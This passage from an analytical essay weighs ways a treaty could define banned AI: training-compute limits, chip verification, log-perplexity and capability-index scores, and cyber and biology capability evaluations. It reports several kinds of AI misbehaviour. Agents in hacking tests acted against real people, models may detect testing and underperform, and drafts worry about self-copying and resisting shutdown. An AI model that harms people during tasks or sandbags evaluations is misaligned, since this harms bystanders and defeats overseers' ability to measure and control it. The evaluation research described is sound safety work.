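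|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about tenfold a year. This is in the middle of the current estimates. Ho's 80 per cent interval runs from 2 to 50, and he says his answer might change from day to day. At a tenfold annual fall, the strictest proposed ban would, within three years, allow models as capable as the loosest one allows today.

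GPT-5, released in August 2025, took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 66 times Scher and colleagues' limit. If *k* is 10, a developer could train an equally capable model within that limit by about the middle of 2027. If *k* is 3, this would take until 2029, and if *k* is 2, until 2031.

The size limit for exempting small clusters from monitoring also has to shrink by a factor of *k* each year to give the same protection. With *k* at 10, a limit of 16 H100s falls to 1.6 after one year and 0.16 after two, which is about the power of a home computer. Scher and colleagues don't want home computers to be monitored, and they doubt that it is possible.

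### Why the estimates disagree

The simplest way to measure *k* is to pick a level of ability and track how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this wherever at least three models reached the same level with successively less compute. Few developers publish their compute, so a couple of outliers can ruin the estimate. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute a month after Grok 4's release. A naive calculation compounds that gain monthly and gives an improvement of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year.

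More careful estimates still vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds annual gains of 16-fold or 60-fold among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on the averaging method. Its author expects about 20-fold for the following year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Prices provide a partly independent check. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a hard science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

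These studies partly measure different things. MIRI looks at how little compute a follower needs to catch up, so its figure includes gains from better data and from lessons learned from the leaders' models. Every legal developer under a treaty would be a follower, which favours using the higher estimates.

A ban on larger training runs might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes a compute limit outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a study led by Gundlach, compared old and new kinds of model trained at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an efficiency advantage over its predecessor of about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. When the results are extrapolated to the largest models, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the measured progress from 2017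 to 2023. Both changes give larger savings in larger runs, so much of the apparent progress came from developers using more compute. If a treaty stopped runs from growing, that part of the gain would stop as well.

This is a good reason to doubt that an industry under a compute cap would keep improving tenfold a year. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolates from there to 10²³. It also doesn't test improvements in data and post-training, which Ho suspects drove much of the recent progress. He points out that models became more capable over the past year although training compute hardly grew. A treaty that fails if *k* is 10 would be risky, even if drafters hope for a value of 2 or 3 under a ban.

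Progress may also come in jumps. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of progress at the slower historical rate. An inspectorate that lowered its limit on a fixed schedule could fall two years behind as soon as someone made such a discovery. The draft's restrictions on research would therefore have to keep *k* close to 1, but inspectors can't tell from chip logs whether someone has found a more efficient training method. Barnett adds that AI able to do the research itself could drive progress at run time, where a training limit doesn't apply.

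### The case for counting anyway

Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit what models can do than limit training compute, but that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a compute limit does not require anyone to guess what form the danger will take.

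A compute limit also does well on two of the requirements for an AI definition. A developer can work out beforehand whether a training run is legal, and inspectors from rival states should get nearly the same total if the treaty specifies what to count.

Critics reply that existing rules are not this objective in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments rely on developers' self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical way to check them. The thresholds have also stayed fixed while the compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months. *Beyond Training* concludes that a compute threshold is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but cannot govern what happens after training.

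Supporters of a ban can accept most of this. A low enough threshold would cover every dangerous model, though it would also prohibit many safe ones. However, a low threshold is much harder to verify than a high one.

### Checking the count through chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: watching the chips in declared facilities, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones.

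Inspectors in a declared facility can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared job to check whether the results match. If they still have doubts, they can switch the chips off. They would also need to tell training from ordinary use. This is feasible with today's methods, but Barnett warns that later methods might blur the difference. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could resist a hostile state, so the first inspectors would have to work on site.

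New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. If a factory refused inspection, other states could cut off its supply of equipment.

Finding hidden chips is the weak point of a compute limit. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, mainly from its cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. The evidence for these detection limits is thin. The figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source analysis, whose classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may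 do better, especially with informants and sales records.

These sizes matter because of how quickly each cluster could cross the proposed lines. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the times are:

| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
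| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Current methods could verify a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because breaking it in a reasonable time would take a cluster large enough that satellites would probably detect it. To verify a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find a cluster that could fit in a shipping container. Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for, and a container-sized cluster would need only about 100 of those.

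Enforcing a compute limit is difficult but not hopeless. AI chips usually last only a few years in service, so a hidden stock would dwindle if no new ones leaked out. A secret project would also need skilled people, any of whom might talk. But the lowest limits, which are the safest, are also the hardest to check, and each year of algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the limit further. Deliberate evasion, such as spreading one run across many small sites, would make detection even harder.

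Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The treaty would then need a trustworthy measure of general ability as well as a count of operations.

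## Can a single score of general ability mark the line?

A count of FLOP misses improvements in training methods, but a score that describes the resulting model would reflect them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a score in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and log-perplexity is the closest thing their call has to a unit for measuring that.

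### Guessing the next word

A base model reads some text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To score it, researchers take a text it has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. They take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the method with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose two models read it and give these (invented) probabilities to the words that follow "I":

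| Token | Model A | −ln | Model B | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.16 | 1.83 |
| Average | | 2.30 | | 1.61 |

Model B did better because it assigned "chocolate" a higher probability. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log probability per token, which gives 10 for Model A and 5 for Model B. Model A's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

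Pachocki argues for measuring intelligence by how well a model predicts text, because a good predictor is also a good compressor of text, and most other AI techniques only use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. For instance, predicting the next line of a correct proof is much easier for a model that can follow the proof.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published the scores of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. The last column of this table converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

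| Log-perplexity | Model or ability | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Current models | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | New mathematical results | 47% |
| About 0.68 to 0.7 | Further transformative abilities, which Pachocki expects | 50 to 51% |

On this scale, about ten percentage points separate an early chatbot from a system that does original mathematics, so a legal limit would have to be accurate to about a hundredth.

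It would also have to come soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one. The newer rate is based on less than a year of models, so the exact month is too uncertain to plan a treaty around.

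Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

### Which of its faults could a treaty repair?

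Pachocki names several weaknesses in the score, and the easiest to fix is that it depends on the text used to calculate it. Anthropic has now published a curve too, but each company used its own code as the text. Outsiders can therefore compare how steeply the two curves fall but not how low they are, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the exchange.

A treaty body could write a common test set from text newer than any model's training data, keep it secret, and run every base model on it. The body would also have to correct for tokenizers, the rules by which models split text into tokens. Suppose a third model splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate" and gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The whole word still gets 0.16, as in Model B, but the same total error is now spread over four tokens, so the average drops from 1.61 to 1.21. Dividing the total error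 by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this false improvement.

Something close to a single score already works on public models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov scored the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on new web text, code and miscellaneous documents, correcting for differences between tokenizers. Scores on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated. This partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that OpenAI's newer models may look better on code because the company trained them on more of it. Individual datasets agreed less consistently, so a treaty would need a broad mixture of text, and states would argue about what to include, such as how much Chinese text.

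Secrecy also prevents developers from checking a planned model against the test text, which is a problem if crossing the limit is a crime. The treaty body could publish a practice set from the same sources, so that developers could stop a training run safely short of the limit. Developers can track log-perplexity while a model is still training, which is an advantage over most tests.

A better test set would not strengthen the weak connection between the score and particular tasks. When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki sees unpublished models, so his expectation for 0.68 to 0.7 is informed, but it is still a guess. States could avoid relying on it by setting the limit at a score that existing models have already reached. They could then agree not to build models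 beyond that limit yet, without having to predict what those models could do.

A harder problem is that nobody knows how low log-perplexity can go. It can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would sometimes guess wrong. If the floor is 0.6, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.3, it has removed about a sixth. Equal steps on the scale may therefore be very unequal steps in ability. If a treaty lowered or raised its limit by 0.02 a year, its parties would not know how much they were conceding, though frequent review would help a little.

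### The missing half

Log-perplexity describes the base model and leaves out everything that developers do to it afterwards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but sees this as a drawback for a limit. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his reply to Pachocki compares log-perplexity with AECI, a capability index, for several OpenAI models. Oaoage gives the figures:

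| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A ban on models with log-perplexity below 0.88 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was far more capable. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 came largely from reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. On a smaller scale, three versions of Claude Sonnet also differ in capability despite nearly equal log-perplexity, with index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

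Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar log-perplexity, though they are almost three years apart. A limit based on log-perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. It would have worked better in 2026, when pre-training began to improve quickly again.

A treaty might allow for post-training by tightening the limit every year, and Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much tightening that would take. He fitted an equation that uses a model's log-perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure built from many benchmarks. At constant log-perplexity, models gained 6.9 points a year, or 52 per cent of the best open-weight models' overall gain (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). He concludes that a cap could at most halve the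 speed of progress.

Even that may be optimistic, because the models in his sample come from a period without a cap, when laboratories could divide their effort between pre-training and other work. Under a cap, they would put all of it into the other work. Kaplan worries that reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous route. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's objections, that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train and then make a large jump as soon as the limit moved.

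A very low log-perplexity shows that a model predicts text well, but a high one doesn't show that the model is weak. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be arbitrarily capable.

### Is it better than counting FLOP?

A single score can mark the line, at least for pre-training. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thinks it is much better than compute because so much recent acceleration comes from efficiency. A log-perplexity limit stops a laboratory at the same model quality however efficient its methods become, so the treaty's drafters would not need to know how fast algorithms improve.

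Mowshowitz thinks log-perplexity is a good candidate for one of several measures. He complains that it misses "at least half the picture" and that differences in tokenizers, data and training make it hard to compare or regulate. He still wants every leading laboratory to publish its scores, and thinks how scores change within one family of models matters most at first.

A treaty could limit how far each developer may improve on its own previous model without a review. This limit would not require a common test set at first. But the leading laboratory would keep its lead, and a new developer would have no previous model to improve on.

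Compute also still has an advantage for inspectors, who can trace chips to look for a secret training run. Log-perplexity can't help them find one because they need the model to measure it.

### Combining many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures finished models, so it includes most of what log-perplexity leaves out. No single benchmark separates models across the whole range of ability, so the index estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, from one large table of results. It assumes that

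score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* says how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If *a* is 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent and a model two units better scores 88. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that fit the whole table best. Two models can get comparable scores without having taken the same tests, provided that enough other models link those tests together.

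Only differences between *C* and *D* affect the result, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the current scale since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

If a treaty banned models that score above 160, four models would be over the line in Epoch's scores up to the start of August 2026: Claude Fable 5 (162.5), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7), Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1). But all four have 90 per cent confidence intervals that extend below 160, and three other models have best estimates under 160 with intervals that extend above it. The treaty would ban none of these seven models if an inspector had to prove that a model was over the line, and all seven if the developer had to prove that it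 was under.

Fable 5's interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress at the current rate. Some models have much wider intervals. Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored 143.8 with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8, so it could have been an ordinary model for its time or better than anything else on the market.

More data would narrow these intervals, but they don't account for uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. The model o3 scores 149 on AECI and 147 on Epoch's index, so a limit of 148 would ban it under AECI and allow it under Epoch's. Because the scores are estimated together, new results can also change the score of an old, unchanged model. If a treaty froze the list of benchmarks, the best models would eventually score near 100 per cent on all of them.

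Even if the index were stable, a score of 160 would not correspond to a fixed level of danger. The index measures how well a model does on whatever people have chosen to test, which has lately included a lot of mathematics and coding. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in their ability to break into networks, and a specialist model that can design viruses but fails at everything else would get a low score. The same general ability can also become more or less dangerous as software defences change.

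### A trigger or a definition?

An error of two points in a general-ability score is tolerable if the score only triggers extra scrutiny, as the European Union's compute threshold does, but not if it triggers a ban. The score could be a better trigger for scrutiny than compute because it is based on the model's performance.

Neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposes defining prohibited AI by a single number. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The case for using a single score is strongest if states want a freeze and care little about false positives. They could ban any base model with a lower log-perplexity on a common test set than today's best, and accept that post-training would continue.

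The two scores complement each other as a trigger for inspection. A rule could require an inspection if a base model's log-perplexity is below 0.88 or the finished model's index score is above 140. Among the four OpenAI models in the comparison with AECI, GPT-4.5 meets the first condition, o1 and o3 meet the second, and GPT-4o meets neither. The developer would have to report log-perplexity before post-training began, and the index score before release and again after any substantial further training. Inspectors would then test the models that met either condition for the abilities the treaty covers.

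## Can tests of dangerous capabilities mark the line?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests a model for one harmful ability instead of general ability. For example, an inspector can give a model a computer network and see whether it can break in. Laboratories and governments already run these evaluations for hacking and for help with biological weapons.

### From a threat to a rating

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and the steps they would need to take. They choose tasks that stand in for those steps, since they can't test a model by letting it attack a real power grid. Then they try to get the model's best performance (elicitation), score it, and apply a rule that turns the scores into a rating.

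OpenAI calls its highest rating "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies for this rating in hacking if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws unknown to the software's makers in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and develop working attacks on them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. A "hardened" system is one whose owner has put serious effort into securing it.

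OpenAI tested its model Astra on benchmarks and had experts test it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, but it didn't use a formula to get from the results to the rating, and the threshold's wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

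OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and restricted access to its hacking abilities, then released it two days after announcing the rating. A ban that used the rating's wording would have made Astra illegal.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The simplest hacking tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level challenges of Britain's AI Security Institute. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

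These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack involves a sequence of dozens of steps. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that the challenges are unrealistic and represent defensive monitoring poorly. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, whole simulated networks that a model must work through by itself.

One range, called The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. But the network was small, with weak security and a route through it that the designers had planted. It also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

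The institute spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Security experts reviewed its design, and it has no planted route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models took it over in every completed run. The medians come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

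| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

What an inspector could conclude from the test depends on its conditions, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes most fully. The range had automated security controls but no team watching and responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended. They had no passwords, but they in effect started as intruders who already had a foothold. But they had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

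The institute also switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse harmful requests. Testing without safeguards measures the capabilities available to the developer, or to a thief who stole the weights. A treaty meant to address either risk would have to use this kind of test, although it shows little about what ordinary customers could do, which requires a test with the safeguards on.

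The institute thinks its results support OpenAI's Critical rating, because the models carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The best objection is the setup error, since the rating requires an attack "end-to-end" and the error did part of the first stage for the models. OpenAI's own tests provide some of the missing evidence. They found that Astra could take control of a computer whose browser opened a malicious file, which is one way for an intruder to get a foothold. The next version of Zero Energy will test the two starting points separately.

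### What does a failed test prove?

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed if it were tested differently. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the institute says it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. When the institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens on each range, the model was still improving when it reached the limit, so the tests didn't show how much further it could have got.

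Mythos Preview also failed a range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial part, so the test didn't measure its ability to attack industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of the model solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). If an official had certified "Mythos Preview" as safe for industrial systems based on the first result, the certification would have applied to a name shared by at least two different sets of weights.

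Failures are still useful evidence when the model is far from the line. If a model cannot solve beginners' challenges after evaluators have worked hard to help it succeed, it is very unlikely to be able to take over a hardened network. The uncertainty is greatest for models that nearly pass, which are the ones states would argue about. A model might also fail because it detects that it is being tested and performs below its ability.

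Laboratories have dealt with this by adding safeguards when they could not rule out that a model was dangerous. On 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before confirming the rating, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and tightened security around the model (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic did much the same for biology in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

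If a treaty banned a model until its dangerous capabilities were ruled out, a suspicious government could refuse indefinitely to rule them out, and the developer could never prove that government wrong. But if inspectors have to prove that a model has a dangerous capability, they will clear some dangerous models because they didn't test them thoroughly enough.

Trying harder to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. The AI Security Institute gave its test agents internet access because attackers have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and resumed most testing around the beginning of October, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The restrictions make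 the tests safer but less like the attacks they are meant to represent. A treaty would have to specify whether an untested model is legal while testing is suspended.

### Does a higher score mean more damage?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months). Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which scores still had room to rise.

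It looked instead at what happened in practice after Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. This increase doesn't prove a big advance in capability, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the work. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

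The developers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model is much better at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them is unclear and may consist largely of fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. That could still help an attacker considerably by saving expert time.

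A treaty therefore has to choose between banning an ability and banning the danger that a model adds. Mythos Preview can clearly find flaws, but if older models could already find most of them, its developer could argue that it adds little danger. A ban on the ability avoids that argument but may have to cover the older models too.

### Testing whether AI helps people in biology

The usual fear in biology is that a model will help someone make a weapon, so evaluators measure uplift, or how much better people do with the model than without it. The quickest test is a set of questions. Leading models already beat experts on several question sets, and they also help beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices took computer-based biology tests with or without AI. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 to over 17 per cent and multiplied their odds of a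 correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI averaged 0.277 out of 1, and those without it averaged 0.051.

The effect was much harder to find in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

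The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. So few people finished that the trial could hardly have settled whether AI helps. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 640 participants to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low success rate.

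Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong details, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

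The laboratory trial resembles the real danger much more closely than the question sets do, and its result suggests that a treaty based on question sets would have relied on an exaggerated measure of how much the models of mid-2025 helped novices. The result doesn't show that current models are harmless, because the trial took eight weeks, the results appeared six months later, and developers have released several generations of models since then. An inspectorate that waited for such trials would always be judging outdated models. The trial also involved only beginners, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained virologist.

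### Would two evaluators reach the same rating?

The leading laboratories' thresholds for biological danger sound alike but require different evidence. In their 2025 policies, the main lines for help to people without much expertise were roughly these:

| Developer | Threshold | What an evaluator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | How far novices now exceed what they could have done in 2021 |
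| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons | How much such people gain, including in using the weapon |
| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | How much they gain, how many would try, and how many people they would hurt |

Suppose three evaluators accept the estimate of 1.42 from Hong and colleagues. OpenAI's evaluator has to decide whether that is "meaningful" and Anthropic's whether it is "significant", but neither threshold gives a number. Google DeepMind's evaluator can't decide without estimating how many people want to make a biological weapon. The three could therefore disagree even if they were all competent and honest.

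The word "hardened" causes a similar problem in tests of hacking ability. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in simulated network attacks and in vulnerability research, but only about half the time in avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But OpenAI rated the same model Critical partly because it succeeded against a hardened browser and operating system.

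These findings don't strictly contradict each other, because a model can fail against some targets and succeed against others, and "fully hardened" may be a stricter standard. But if a treaty banned models that can attack hardened targets, one side could cite OpenAI's finding as evidence of a violation and the other could cite Irregular's as evidence of compliance. The treaty could avoid this dispute by listing the exact systems to attack, with their software versions and defences. Those systems would have to be replaced regularly, since a system hardened in 2026 will have well-known flaws by 2028.

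Evaluators also differ in how many chances they give a model. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks includes several that report the average success of a single attempt, while others count a task as solved if any of several attempts works. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time, the score depends heavily on *k*:

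| Attempts allowed | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 8 | 57% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 16 | 81% |

Epoch AI lists scoring rules that use all four numbers of attempts. If the legal limit were 50 per cent, the same model would be legal under the first rule and illegal under the others. Allowing many attempts is realistic when a hacker can fail unnoticed, but less so when a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

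Two evaluators could get nearly the same score if a treaty fixed the tasks, tools, tokens, attempts and safeguards, though this would limit how they could draw out the model's full capabilities. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute agreed about a model that solved every run, which shows that experts can apply a loosely worded threshold to a very clear case but leaves open whether they would agree on a less clear one.

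### How long does a test last?

Hacking tests have gone from too hard to too easy very quickly:

| Test | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag challenges | No model could complete one before April 2025 | 73% in April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 in April 2026 | 6 of 10 in May |
| Cooling Tower | Unsolved in April 2026 | 3 of 10 in May |
| ExploitBench | Still separated the best models in June 2026 | 100% by September |
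| Zero Energy | Built over five months | Solved in every completed run on first use |

According to Epoch AI, people first thought that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking partly because models were already scoring near the maximum on the tests. Newer tests, including ExploitBench, showed that Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities.

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. When Astra got a perfect score, OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into its training data, and built a new version from 20 flaws made public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The older answers may have leaked, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Either way, a ban on models that score above 50 per cent would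 cover Astra if regulators used the original test, but not if they used the new one.

The highest possible score isn't always 100 per cent, either. The developers of another benchmark, ExploitGym, estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of its 898 flaws allow the attack that the test requires. A treaty that banned models for scoring above 75 per cent would therefore never ban any. Noze gives Astra's score as 42.4 per cent, which is about two-thirds of the highest possible score if that is 65 per cent.

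A test that every leading model passes can still support a ban on the ability it measures. Inspectors could use existing tests to show that most leading models have the hacking trait in the American superintelligence bill. A treaty that allows today's models and bans more capable ones faces a greater difficulty, because it needs tests that no current model can pass. The institute expected Zero Energy to last as a test much longer than it did. An inspectorate would therefore have to keep several harder ranges in preparation, and human experts would have to attack each one first to check that it can be solved.

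## Can tests of autonomy and self-improvement mark the line?

Hacking and biology tests mostly measure what a model could do for a person directing it. People who want to ban superintelligence worry more about what a model might do by itself, so their drafts name behaviors such as copying itself, resisting shutdown and automating AI research. Most of these require a model to complete long tasks without help, which is the ability evaluators have measured most carefully.

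### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure called the time horizon. It rates a model by how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks the model can complete.

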